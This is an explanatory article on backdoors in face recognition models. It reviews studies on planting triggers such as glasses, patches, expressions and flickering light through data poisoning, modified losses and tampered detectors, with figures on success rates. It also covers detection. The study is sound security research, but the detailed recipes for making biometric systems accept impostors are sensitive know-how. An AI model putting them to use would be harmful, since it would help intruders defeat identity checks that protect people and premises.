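# Backdoors in face recognition models and the cost of detecting them

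## What is a backdoor in a face recognition model?

A face recognition model is a neural network that takes a photograph of a face and either names the person or turns the face into a list of numbers that other software can compare with stored ones. Phones use these models to unlock, and security systems use them to check who is in front of a camera. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in the model. The model still works normally on ordinary photographs, but when a face carries a particular pattern or object (the trigger), it gives the result the attacker chose, such as another person's name. The trigger can be a pair of sunglasses. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the earliest demonstrations of backdoors in neural networks to 2017.

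A working system usually contains several networks. *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a survey that also reports experiments, describes a typical chain in which one network finds the face in the picture, another checks that it belongs to a live person and not to a printed photograph, and a third recognises it. An attacker can plant a backdoor in any of them. But only the recognition network learns from a list of named people, and the way training uses that list explains much about the network's backdoors.

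### How a model learns to tell people apart

Training starts from a large collection of photographs, each labeled with the person it shows. Each person is one identity, and N is the number of identities. The network turns each photograph into a vector called the embedding. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), a training method that later backdoor studies also use, has embeddings of 512 numbers. A final layer holds one weight vector of the same length for each identity. The model multiplies the embedding by each weight vector to get N scores, one per identity, and the highest score determines its answer.

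Training usually measures how wrong the answers are with the softmax loss. This loss converts the N scores into probabilities, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results, then takes the negative logarithm of the correct person's probability. The loss is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows as the probability shrinks. Training adjusts the weights of the network and the final layer together, step by step, to reduce the average loss.

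ArcFace changes this recipe in two places. It scales embeddings and weight vectors to a fixed length, so that a score depends only on the angle between them, and each weight vector comes to act as a centre around which one person's photographs gather. It also adds a margin m to the angle between a photograph and its own centre, which makes the task harder than it really is. For a single photograph the loss is

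L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θⱼ) ) ]

where θ is the angle to the right person's centre, θⱼ is the angle to the centre of some other identity j, and the sum runs over the N − 1 other identities. Deng and colleagues set the scale s to 64 and m to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees.

For example, a photograph might lie 30 degrees from its own centre and 60 degrees from the centre of a lookalike. Without the margin, the two scores are 64·cos 30° = 55.4 and 64·cos 60° = 32. The softmax then puts practically all the probability on the right person, so training has practically nothing left to correct. With the margin, the first score drops to 33.3 and the probability to about 79%, so training keeps pulling the photograph towards its centre. This produces a tight cluster for each person, with clear gaps between clusters.

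### Naming a face and comparing two faces

A closed-set classifier keeps the final layer after training and assigns every photograph, even one of a stranger, to one of its N people. This may be adequate for a fixed list, but it is awkward when the list changes, because each new person needs a new weight vector and more training. The layer also grows with the number of identities. At 512 weights per identity, it has about 44 million weights for 85,000 identities and over 2 billion for 4 million.

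Modern systems mostly discard the classification layer and keep the rest as a feature extractor. Deng and colleagues do this at test time, on people who are not in the training set. Cao, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *VGGFace2*, likewise take a vector of 2,048 numbers from the layer next to the classifier. When a person enrols, the system stores an embedding. Later it computes a new one from the camera image and measures their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system declares a match. In this setup, called open-set recognition, N describes only the training set, so a model trained on 85,000 celebrities may control a door for fifty employees who are not among them. The finished model no longer contains a list of identities, which complicates the search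 for backdoors.

A face comparison system can make two kinds of error, and Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* gives the standard measures. The false match rate is how often the system accepts two different people as the same person. The false non-match rate is how often it fails to match two images of one person. For example, a test built by Le Roux and colleagues uses 2,048 photographs of 256 people, which form 7,168 same-person pairs and 2,088,960 different-person pairs. If a system at a given threshold accepts 2,089 of the different-person pairs and rejects 143 of the same-person pairs, its false match rate is 0.1% and its false non-match rate is 2%.

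A stricter threshold lowers the false match rate but makes the model miss more same-person pairs, so researchers usually fix one rate and report the other. In *WebFace260M*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2022) fixed the false match rate at one in 100,000. At that rate, a model trained on an older collection, MS1MV2, missed 9.88% of same-person pairs, and a model trained on their own cleaned collection missed 2.98%. The false match rate has to be that low because a search compares one face with everybody enrolled. With 10,000 people enrolled, a rate of one in 100,000 still produces a false match in roughly one search in ten.

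### Stamping a trigger on a photograph

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues), which introduced the best-known method of searching for backdoors, defines a backdoor as a hidden pattern trained into a network that produces unexpected behaviour if and only if a specific trigger is present. Training a model to identify Barack Obama's face as Bill Gates is ordinary data poisoning rather than a backdoor under this definition, because it involves no trigger. Testing the model on photographs of Obama would expose it.

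One formula describes how a trigger gets into an image:

x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·P

Here x is the clean photograph, P is the pattern, and M is the mask, a grid with one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where M is 0 the photograph stays as it was, and where M is 1 the pattern replaces it. Values in between blend the two. With M = 0.3, for example, a pixel of brightness 200 under a pattern value of 50 becomes 0.7·200 + 0.3·50 = 155. A patch trigger's mask is zero nearly everywhere. One patch that Le Roux and colleagues use covers 15 by 15 pixels of a 112 by 112 image, less than 2% of it. A diffuse trigger, such as a faint wave across the whole face, has a mask above zero at every pixel. The formula only approximates a physical object like a pair of glasses, because light and pose change how the object looks to the camera.

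The most common way to plant a backdoor is to add photographs stamped with a trigger to the training set. The poisoning rate β is the share of training images that the attacker has altered. Guo and colleagues separately measure the share altered within a single identity, which can be much larger. The MS1MV2 dataset has 5.8 million images, with an average of 68 per identity. An attacker who alters 20 of one person's 68 images has poisoned 29% of that identity's images but only about 0.0003% of the dataset.

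An attacker can poison training data with or without changing the labels. In poison-label poisoning, the attacker stamps the pattern on photographs of many different people and relabels them all as one target identity. Because these images show different faces and share only the pattern, the loss falls fastest when the network learns to move the embedding towards the target's centre in response to the pattern alone. The unmodified photographs preserve ordinary recognition. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker stamps only photographs of the target and keeps their labels. The network still learns to associate the pattern with the target, but someone who checks the labels against the faces finds no errors.

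A backdoor also has to be hard to notice, which for Guo and colleagues means that the model is about as accurate on clean images as one without a backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the result the attacker wants. To measure it for a classifier, the tester adds the trigger to photographs of everyone except the target and counts how many are identified as the target. The target's own photographs are excluded because they would be identified that way without the trigger. An extractor doesn't output names, so Le Roux and colleagues use the false match rate between different people when the trigger is present. If a system normally has a false match rate of 0.1%, an attack success rate of 90% means that the trigger makes false matches 900 times as frequent.

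### Whom the trigger turns into whom

Most research concerns the all-to-one, or universal, backdoor. A classifier with this backdoor identifies any face wearing the trigger as one target identity. An open-set system has no such target identity, so the trigger instead makes all faces wearing it match one another. Le Roux and colleagues describe the backdoor as reserving a region of the embedding space for triggered faces. To exploit it, an accomplice enrols while wearing the trigger, and anyone who later wears the same trigger passes as the accomplice.

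A one-to-one backdoor, also called label-specific, makes the model mistake one particular person for another specific person when the first wears the trigger. The trigger has no effect on anyone else. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker might restrict a trigger to certain classes of input to escape detection, since their own detection method looks for a pattern that works on everybody.

The master face backdoor would be the most dangerous of these if it worked reliably. It makes a single triggered face match many people who enrolled normally, so the attacker needs no accomplice. It is also hard to achieve, because training pushes different people's clusters of embeddings apart, and one embedding can hardly lie close to all of them.

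### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs modified, often imperceptibly, to make an untampered model fail. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), one of the papers that introduced backdoors, describes adversarial examples as bugs in untampered models, whereas an attacker inserts a backdoor into the model. The number of images a modification works on is not a very reliable distinction. Wang and colleagues say that an adversarial modification works on only one image while a trigger works on any, but Gu and colleagues already mention universal perturbations that fool a model on many images, and Le Roux and colleagues test a printed mask, optimised against untampered extractors, that gives everyone who wears it a similar embedding. In use, this mask is hard to tell from an all-to-one backdoor.

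A backdoor differs from an adversarial pattern in that the attacker tampers with the model. To make an adversarial pattern, an attacker has to search computationally for weaknesses the model already has, and the resulting pattern may be large or conspicuous. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the trigger first and the model is trained to respond to it, so the trigger can be an everyday object. Gu and colleagues expect backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples are eliminated, because networks are supposed to recognise properties of an image and respond to them.

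### How many identities

N differs greatly between the models in backdoor research and the models in use. Wang and colleagues tested their search on a classifier built from the video clips in YouTube Faces. Cao and colleagues report that the full set covers 1,595 people, and preprocessing left 1,283. Wang and colleagues also used models derived from VGG-Face, which was built with 2.6 million photographs (Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman, *Deep Face Recognition*, 2015). Large-margin extractors such as ArcFace are trained on photographs of far more people.

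| Training set | Identities (N) | Images | Images per identity | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Faces, as used in backdoor research | 1,283 | 375,645 | about 293 | Wang and colleagues |
| VGG-Face | 2,622 | 2.6 million | about 1,000 | Cao and colleagues |
| MS1MV2 | about 85,000 | 5.8 million | 68 | Zhu and colleagues |
| WebFace260M, before cleaning | 4 million | 260 million | 65 | Zhu and colleagues |
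| WebFace42M, the cleaned version | 2 million | 42 million | 21 | Zhu and colleagues |

N is about 3,100 times larger in WebFace260M than in the YouTube Faces classifier. The cleaned version, WebFace42M, is the fairer comparison because Zhu and colleagues train on it, and its N is still more than 1,500 times larger. Zhu and colleagues also list two larger private datasets from 2015, one from Google with 8 million identities and one from Facebook with 10 million. The number of images per person has fallen, from about a thousand in VGG-Face to 21 in WebFace42M.

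### Who could plant one

An attacker who supplies training data has the least control, and can alter images and perhaps labels, but not the loss or the training schedule. The supplier need not be a company with a contract, because the large collections come from the open web. Cao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both downloaded their photographs through search engines. Cao and colleagues then cleaned their data by training a classifier for each person and discarding photographs that scored below 0.5. A filter of this kind would probably catch many poison-label images, which show the wrong face under a name, but would be much less likely to catch clean-label images, which show the right face.

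A contractor who trains the model can do far more than poison the data, because they can also change the loss or set weights by hand. In the arrangement that Gu and colleagues describe, the customer specifies the architecture and sends the data, the contractor returns the trained weights, and the customer accepts them if they are accurate enough on a private set of test images. This test does not detect the backdoor, because the customer's images do not contain the trigger. Wang and colleagues raise the case of a rogue employee at the company that trains the model, who has much the same opportunities.

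The third possibility is a publisher of pretrained weights. Deng and colleagues publicly released their data, code and trained models, and many developers start from downloads like these. An attacker can take a clean model, add a backdoor and post the result as an improved version. Le Roux and colleagues produced their backdoored extractors by training clean ones further, so an attacker does not have to train a model from scratch.

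These routes leave the defender with different things to examine. An organisation that trained its own model on bought data still has every training image. One that received a finished model has only the weights and whatever clean photographs it can collect.

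## How have face classifiers been backdoored?

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), by Chen, Liu and colleagues, describes some of the earliest backdoors in face recognition. The attacker doesn't know the network's design and has never seen the rest of the training data, but can slip a few images into it, as someone on a company's data collection team could. The researchers trained DeepID, a face recognition network, on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people from YouTube Faces. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the target's name a probability above 85%.

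### One photograph or one pattern

Chen and colleagues call the trigger a key. Their attack that needed the fewest poisoned images used a single photograph as the key. They made five copies of it with slight random noise and added them to the training data under another person's name. In one case, they labeled a photograph of Kevin Satterfield as Louisa Baileche. They then tested the model on the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies. In all ten repetitions of the experiment, the model gave the attacker's chosen name for every test image.

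The noise changed each colour value by at most 5 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the test images were nearly identical to the five in the training data. The experiment therefore shows that the network can memorise a mislabeled photograph, but not that a new photograph of Satterfield would pass as Baileche. This hardly counts as a backdoor under Wang and colleagues' definition, because the attacker adds no trigger to the face.

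A pattern key is meant to work on any face that carries the pattern, but it takes more images. Chen and colleagues pasted pictures of glasses onto photographs of random people and relabeled the photographs as the target person. With medium-sized purple sunglasses or black-framed reading glasses, 57 altered images gave an attack success rate of about 90%.

Chen and colleagues also blended a pattern of random noise into whole photographs. At 20% strength, the pattern was hard to see in the training images. After training on 115 such images, the model identified 97% of faces as the target when the pattern was blended in at 50% strength, but only 54% at 20%. An attacker can therefore hide a faint trigger in the training data and use a strong one later. The same method worked for the purple sunglasses, where 57 faint copies were enough for a success rate above 90%. It nearly failed for the black-framed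 glasses, where 57 images with the largest frames gave a success rate of 7%. It took 577 images to get every pattern above 90%. The researchers suggest that sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes.

The attacker's 57 images are only about 0.01% of the dataset, but that is a lot for one person. To keep frequently photographed people from dominating, the researchers drew 90 images of each person in every pass through the training data, and 57 is more than half that number.

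Starting from a clean network did not reliably prevent the backdoor. Chen and colleagues repeated the attacks on VGG-Face, retraining only its last layer on the poisoned data. The visible sunglasses now needed 230 images to exceed 90% success, but the random pattern needed only 11 to reach 99.9%. They also tried a simple filter on two attacks, removing the 5% of training images that differed most from the average image, but it caught none of the altered ones.

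Real glasses were less reliable than glasses digitally added to photographs. The researchers photographed five friends from five angles, each wearing a pair of sunglasses and then a pair of reading glasses. They tested each friend on a model whose training data included photographs of the other four wearing the glasses, along with digitally edited photographs. With 40 altered images in total, two of the five friends passed as the target in every sunglasses photograph, but the other three did not even with 200. With the reading glasses, 80 altered images were enough for every friend to pass from at least one angle, which may be all an intruder needs if they can try several times.

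### Backdooring a finished model

Someone who downloads a published model usually gets the weights without the training photographs. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) showed how an attacker can plant a backdoor without those photographs. One of its examples was VGG-Face, a classifier that identifies 2,622 people.

The attacker first constructs the trigger. They choose its outline, such as the Apple logo, and pick a neuron in one of the middle layers that has strong connections to the layer before it. A neuron is a unit that computes one number from the previous layer's outputs. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the colours inside the outline to make the neuron's output as high as possible. In one case the output rose from 0 to 107.

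To replace the missing photographs, the attacker runs another optimisation for each identity, starting from an average face and changing the pixels until the model assigns the picture to that identity with high confidence. Most of these pictures look nothing like the person, but they work as substitutes in training. Finally, the attacker retrains the layers after the chosen neuron on pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair has no trigger and keeps its own label, and the other has the trigger and the target's label. This strengthens the connection between the neuron and the target.

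This attack takes longer as N grows, because the attacker has to reconstruct a picture for every identity. On a laptop, constructing the trigger took 13 minutes and retraining took under four hours, but reconstructing the pictures took 5,000 minutes (about three and a half days), or just under two minutes per identity. Liu and colleagues also write that the whole attack takes less than a day, which doesn't fit this measurement. At the measured speed, the 2 million identities of WebFace42M would take the laptop about seven years, although an attacker could use faster hardware.

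With a logo-shaped trigger covering 7% of the picture, the backdoored model identified 95.5% of faces from the original VGG-Face data as the target, and 100% of faces from another collection. People outside the training set are easier to misidentify because the trigger doesn't have to override a strong existing response. Before the attack, for example, the model identified Jennifer Lopez, who was not in the training set, as an actress called Jenn Brown with a confidence of only 0.33. When the researchers skipped the reconstructed pictures and retrained the model on the faces of people outside the training set with the trigger added, the attack worked on 99% of such people but only 36% of those in the training set.

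The trigger's shape also affected the success rate. On known people, a square trigger succeeded 86.8% of the time, but a watermark spread across the picture succeeded only 59.1% of the time. Some layers of the network keep only the highest value in each small region, and Liu and colleagues think a spread-out pattern is less likely to produce that value. Shrinking the trigger to 4% of the picture lowered the success rate to 71.5% and reduced accuracy on clean images by 22.8 percentage points.

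The attacker doesn't need the training data, but has less control over the trigger. They choose its outline, but optimisation determines its colours, so the trigger is a conspicuous multicoloured patch. Liu and colleagues also tried arbitrary triggers, such as real company logos, by strengthening the neurons that responded to them. Accuracy on clean images and the attack success rate were both about 65%.

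### The infected models behind Neural Cleanse

Wang and colleagues backdoored two face recognition models to test their detector. One was a DeepID network trained on YouTube Faces to recognize 1,283 people. The other was a version of VGG-Face adapted to recognize the 65 people in PubFig, a collection of photographs of public figures. The trigger for both was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the picture. The attack succeeded 97.2% of the time on YouTube Faces and 97.0% of the time on PubFig.

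Wang and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 10% to 20%, which for YouTube Faces means roughly 38,000 to 75,000 images. Chen and colleagues had needed only 57 poisoned images with the same collection and type of network. Most of the difference is probably because Wang and colleagues raised the rate until the attack worked more than 95% of the time and had no reason to look for the smallest rate that would work, so their figure doesn't show how many images an attacker needs. A small square in the corner may well also be harder to learn than a pair of sunglasses.

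Wang and colleagues also tested two VGG-Face models that Liu and colleagues had backdoored and shared, one with a square trigger and one with a watermark. They report success rates of 99.9% and 97.6%, much higher than the 86.8% and 59.1% that Liu and colleagues measured on known people. Different settings could explain the gap. In the original experiments, making the square fully opaque instead of 30% transparent raised its success rate from 86.8% to 98.8%.

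### Objects worn on the face

An attacker who uses a digital stamp has to edit the picture between the camera and the model. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) used real objects instead. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven objects: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They started from three networks already trained on VGG-Face data, gave each a new final layer for the ten volunteers, and retrained only the last two layers.

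With β at 25%, six of the seven objects worked 98% to 100% of the time on the VGG16 network. Their lowest success rate on any network was 81%, for white tape. A model without a backdoor scores about 10% on this measure because there are ten names to choose from.

The earrings failed as a trigger, working only 69% of the time on VGG16 and 58% on ResNet50. On DenseNet they worked 85% of the time, but accuracy on clean images fell to 63%, which customers would notice. Adding more poisoned images didn't solve the problem. On VGG16 at β = 40%, the earrings worked 80% of the time, but accuracy on clean images fell to 75%.

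The tattoos were about as small as the earrings, so size does not explain why the earrings failed as a trigger. Wenger and colleagues found that the network relied mainly on the middle of the face, even after training with the earrings as the trigger. When they digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the trigger worked 99% of the time. Moving the sunglasses off the face lowered their success rate from 99% to 81%, and moving the bandana off lowered its rate from 98% to 72%. A network that has already learned to recognise people by their eyes, nose and mouth probably passes little information about the edge of the picture to the layers the attacker can influence.

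A trigger can work without being on the face. Wang and colleagues put a white square in the corner of the picture to keep it off the face, and it still worked 97% of the time, even on the PubFig model, where they retrained only the last four layers. But the square was always in exactly the same place, and its shape and colour did not occur there naturally. An earring, by contrast, moves with the head and may be hidden by hair.

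The main experiment used a very large amount of poison. At β = 25%, by a rough calculation, about 140 photographs with the trigger were labeled with the target's name, compared with about 43 genuine ones. Wenger and colleagues therefore also tested a weaker attacker, who controls the photographs of only ten people in a training set of 75 and wants to pass as one of the other 65. Sunglasses still worked 100% of the time and the bandana 98%, but the success rate fell to 85% for the dots and 68% for the tape.

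All these tests used volunteers whose faces the model had learned and who appeared in the poisoned training images wearing the same objects. An intruder's face would more likely be new to the model, like those of Chen's friends, who had mixed success. The two studies also differ on how much preparation an attacker needs. Chen and colleagues had to mix real photographs of people wearing the glasses with edited ones, while Wenger and colleagues found that edited photographs alone were enough to make the model respond to real sunglasses or a real bandana.

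Backdoors triggered by worn objects are also hard to detect. Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in only 10% of the models with sunglasses as the trigger and in none with the bandana. Spectral Signatures, a method that looks for statistical outliers among the training images, caught fewer than half of the poisoned images, and retraining without the images it caught lowered the attack success rate by less than 2%. Wenger and colleagues think this is because ordinary objects resemble things the network was already trained on, so a face with sunglasses activates many of the same neurons as a face without them.

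*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a method that tries to identify the object that triggers a network's backdoor, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. Its top five guesses included the correct object 74% of the time, compared with 56% for simple brute force.

### Expressions, filters and light

In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) used facial expressions as backdoor triggers: a smile, arched eyebrows, narrowed eyes or a slightly open mouth. Unlike sunglasses, these triggers can't be taken off at a border officer's request. The attacker trains the model on correctly labeled photographs of people with no expression, plus photographs of the same people making the chosen expression, all labeled as the target. Anyone who makes that expression should then pass as the target.

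For systems that work with uploaded pictures, such as dating sites that check profile photographs, Sarkar and colleagues planted one-to-one backdoors triggered by FaceApp filters that make a face look older or younger, add makeup or add a smile. Unlike a sticker, both kinds of trigger change much of the face and look different on each person. Many detection methods assume a small pattern that is always the same.

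A backdoor triggered by a common facial expression is easy to set off by accident. If a smile makes the model identify anyone as the target, the first ordinary user who smiles will activate the backdoor, and so will any test set that includes smiling people. The attack suits places where people are told to keep a neutral face, but it would be easy to discover almost anywhere else.

*Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a backdoor whose trigger is flickering LED light in the room. Most phone cameras read a picture line by line, so a lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice leaves light and dark stripes in the picture. Lamps of different colours leave coloured stripes. The attacker installs such lamps where the victim will register their face, so that the victim's registration photographs contain the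 stripes under the correct name. The attack is therefore clean-label and requires no access to the database. Later the attacker stands under similar light and tries to pass as the victim.

Li and colleagues allowed up to three attempts per login. The best success rate was 88% in simulation and 40% with real lamps and phones. If the attempts were independent, 40% would correspond to about 16% per attempt.

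The operator of a face recognition system can retrain the classifier whenever someone registers, or use a fixed model that only compares new pictures with the registered ones. With a fixed model, the attacker changes the stored picture, not the network, so this is not a backdoor in the model in the usual sense, and inspecting the network's weights could not reveal it.

### From test classifiers to systems in use

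The table gives the main results for classifiers. The figures from Wenger and colleagues are for VGG16, and the figure in brackets is the accuracy of the same model without a backdoor.

| Source | N | Trigger | Altered images | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 1,283 | One photograph | 5 | 100% | 97.5–97.9% (97.8%) |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,283 | Pasted glasses | 57 | about 90% | 97.5–98.0% (97.8%) |
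| Chen and colleagues | 1,283 | Blended random pattern | 115 | 97.4% | 97.8% (97.8%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,622 | Logo-shaped patch | Half of the retraining images | 95.5% | 75.4% (78.0%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,283 | White square | β = 10–20% | 97.2% | 97.5% (98.1%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 65 | White square | β = 10–20% | 97.0% | 95.7% (98.3%) |
| Wenger and colleagues | 10 | Real sunglasses | β = 25% | 100% | 100% (100%) |
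| Wenger and colleagues | 10 | Real earrings | β = 25% | 69% | 92% (100%) |

Most of these attacks reduce accuracy by less than three percentage points, which a customer could easily miss. But the test photographs may be too easy. YouTube Faces has only about two videos per person, so many test images are probably frames from the same videos as the training images. A model could classify those frames well and still have lost accuracy on new photographs.

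Some of the poisoning rates would be unrealistic for a modern training set, because 25% of WebFace42M is more than 10 million images. One person could easily contribute Chen's 57 images, about 0.0001% of WebFace42M, but these experiments don't show whether so few would still work among 2 million identities.

Nearly all of these models are also closed-set classifiers, and their backdoors make an intruder pass as someone in the training set. In an open-set system that person is probably not enrolled, so the intruder would gain nothing by passing as them.

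## Do backdoors work in systems that compare faces instead of naming them?

The model in an open-set system outputs an embedding instead of a name, so a backdoor can only change the embedding of a face with the trigger so that it ends up close to one in the database.

Two studies of backdoors in systems that compare faces seem to contradict each other. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* that attacks designed for classifiers perform badly in open-set systems. But Le Roux and colleagues used ordinary data poisoning on five extractor designs, and in their best cases every pair of different people wearing the trigger matched.

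### An accomplice enrols first

Both studies concern the all-to-one attack. An insider who is entitled to enrol, such as an employee, registers while wearing the trigger, and an intruder later wears the same trigger to pass as the insider. The stored embedding depends mostly on the trigger and very little on the insider's face, so any number of people can pass as the insider by wearing the trigger.

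The poisoning therefore has to train the network to place the embeddings of all triggered faces close together, which is harder than fooling a classifier. A classifier labels a triggered photograph as the target whenever its embedding is closest to the target's centre, but a comparison system matches two triggered photographs only if their embeddings are close to each other. Suppose that two embeddings lie 50 degrees from the target's centre, on opposite sides, and that no other centre is closer. The classifier labels both photographs as the target, but their embeddings are 100 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of −0.17, so no sensible threshold would accept them as a match.

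### Changing the loss

Voth and colleagues tested several well-known recognition models with digital and physical triggers, including sunglasses and a hat. They first planted backdoors in classifiers with at most 100 identities, then used the networks as feature extractors. At a false match rate of 0.1%, each extractor missed more than a third of same-person pairs without a trigger, so a customer would probably have rejected it for poor accuracy before anyone could use the backdoor.

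Their alternative is a new loss function, Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss. Dane (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, a bachelor's thesis that presents an earlier version, describes it as the combination of two losses:

L = L₁ (faces without the trigger) + L₂ (faces with the trigger)

The first part is small when the model behaves normally on faces without the trigger, and the second is small when the model does what the attacker wants on faces with it. The name suggests that the first part keeps the embeddings of faces without the trigger steady, while the second moves the embeddings of faces with it.

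In ordinary poisoning, the attacker can influence the embeddings only through the labels, and the model has to learn both recognition and the backdoor from one loss. With two losses, the attacker can correct the model directly if the backdoor starts to damage ordinary recognition. Dane reports that the method is highly effective against open-set systems, but it requires control of the training code, which a supplier of photographs doesn't have.

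### Poisoned photographs alone

Le Roux and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor without changing the loss. They trained five extractor designs on MS1MV2, using ArcFace or one of two similar large-margin losses, then trained them for another 70 passes through the data with poisoned photographs included. The triggers were a small patch of random colours, a mask pattern and a faint wave across the whole face.

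Poison-label attacks always or almost always succeeded on all five designs, and the extractors remained about as good at ordinary recognition as clean ones. Clean-label attacks were less reliable. On MobileFaceNet, a small network designed for phones, the mask pattern made 97.5% of pairs match and the wave 92.2%, but the patch only 4.1%. Another design, IRSE50, failed to learn ordinary recognition in the clean-label attack with the patch.

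The main poison-label experiments used a very high poisoning rate (β) of 5%. At that rate, about 290,000 of the 5.8 million photographs in MS1MV2 would carry the same person's name, while the average person in the dataset has 68. Anyone who counted the photographs per person would notice, but much lower rates also worked on MobileFaceNet. The clean-label experiments used a rate of 30%, presumably of the target's own photographs, because no single person accounts for 30% of the dataset.

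The two studies probably got different results because they trained their models so differently. Training with a large-margin loss on the 85,000 identities of MS1MV2 produces tight clusters, so triggered photographs that share a label end up close together, which the two-step attack depends on. Training a classifier to separate only 100 people can leave much looser clusters. The studies also used different networks and triggers, so this explanation is not certain. The failure of the classifier attacks in the first study doesn't mean that open-set systems are safe from poisoned data.

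### One face that matches everybody

A master face backdoor would remove the need for an accomplice, because one triggered face would match many people who enrolled normally.

In 2021, Guo and colleagues built a backdoor they called a master key into a Siamese network, which passes two photographs through the same extractor and decides whether they show the same person. The trigger was the attacker's own face. The attacker controlled the training, including the pairs of photographs and their labels, so they could mark pairs containing their own face as showing the same person. The attack worked more than 90% of the time on people who were not in the training set.

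Le Roux and colleagues tried to do the same with large-margin extractors in two ways. In one, they added the trigger to random photographs and shuffled the labels, so that the trigger appeared under many names. In the other, they left the labels alone and added a term to the loss:

L = L_face + λ · (1/nm) · Σ ‖eᵢ − tⱼ‖²

Here L_face is the ordinary recognition loss, eᵢ is one of n embeddings of clean faces, and tⱼ is one of m embeddings of triggered faces. The added term, weighted by λ, is the average squared distance over all pairs of clean and triggered embeddings. Neither method achieved a success rate above 15.2%.

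This is so hard because a good extractor places different people's embeddings nearly at right angles to one another. If they were exactly at right angles, the squares of one face's cosine similarities to all of them would sum to at most 1. At a threshold of 0.3, each match adds at least 0.09 to that sum, so one face could match at most 11 people, however many had enrolled.

Real embeddings are not exactly at right angles to each other, and a poorly trained extractor crowds them together, which makes a master face easier to create. Consistent with this, the highest success rates came from the models that were worst at ordinary recognition.

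A Siamese network can avoid this limit if the stage that compares the two embeddings is trained. That stage can then learn to output "same person" whenever one embedding belongs to the master face, whatever the other embedding is. Cosine similarity is a fixed formula, so an attacker can't train an exception into it. This difference and the greater control that Guo and colleagues gave their attacker are probably the main reasons for the gap between 90% and 15.2%.

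A success rate of 15.2% is still dangerous in a system that searches a whole database. With 50 people enrolled, a triggered face would match seven or eight of them on average.

The models with shuffled labels also worked in the two-step attack, with success rates from 95.5% to 100%. Because a face with the trigger could have any label in training, the network probably learned to give all such faces much the same embedding. That embedding is far from those of most enrolled people, but an accomplice who enrols with the trigger will have it too.

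### Getting past the other networks

An intruder's face has to pass the face detector and the liveness check before it reaches the extractor. Le Roux and colleagues assembled 20 complete systems from two detectors, two liveness checks and five extractors, and planted a backdoor in one network at a time. They added the triggers digitally to the original photographs, before the detector processed them. They measured the result with what they call the survival rate:

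survival rate = share of faces detected × share accepted as live × false match rate at the extractor

The second share counts only faces the detector found, and the false match rate counts only pairs of faces that passed both earlier stages.

In one of these systems, the backdoor was in the MobileFaceNet extractor, which the researchers poisoned with relabeled photographs carrying the small patch. The detector found 99.0% of the triggered faces. The liveness check accepted only 20.5% of those, although they were photographs of live people. Among the faces that passed, 97.8% of pairs of different people matched. The attack's survival rate across all three stages is therefore 0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978, or 19.8%. It fails about four times out of five, nearly always at the liveness check, even though it succeeds almost every time when tested on the extractor alone.

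The formula counts each check once, although the insider and the intruder both have to pass the checks. The 19.8% is best read as the intruder's chance of passing in one attempt after the insider has enrolled. If both had to pass on their first attempt, and their chances were independent, the figure would be about 4%.

The table shows Le Roux and colleagues' results for the same three network designs with the backdoor in different places.

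| Network with the backdoor | Trigger | Detected | Accepted as live | False matches at the extractor | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Extractor | Wave | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Liveness check | Patch | 99.3% | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Liveness check | Glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Liveness check | Wave | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
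| Detector (shifted landmarks) | Patch | 99.5% | 35.5% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Detector (shifted landmarks) | Wave | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |

The highest survival rate, 93.4%, came from a backdoor in the detector, with a clean liveness check and a clean extractor. A detector marks the position of each face and of landmarks such as the eyes. The system then rotates and scales the picture so that the eyes appear in the same place every time. The researchers trained the detector to report landmarks rotated by 30 degrees when the trigger is present, so the next two networks receive a crooked face unlike anything in their training data. The clean extractor can hardly tell such faces apart, and most of them match.

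But the detector's backdoor probably accounts for only part of the 93.4%. When the backdoor was in the liveness check, the extractor was clean and the faces were properly aligned, yet the wave still caused false matches 89.6% of the time, so the wave alone evidently disrupts a clean extractor. The patch caused only 2.9% false matches in the same test, so the rise to 83.3% with the patch as the trigger is much better evidence that misaligned faces confuse the extractor. However, the liveness check stopped most of those faces, and the survival rate was only 29.4%.

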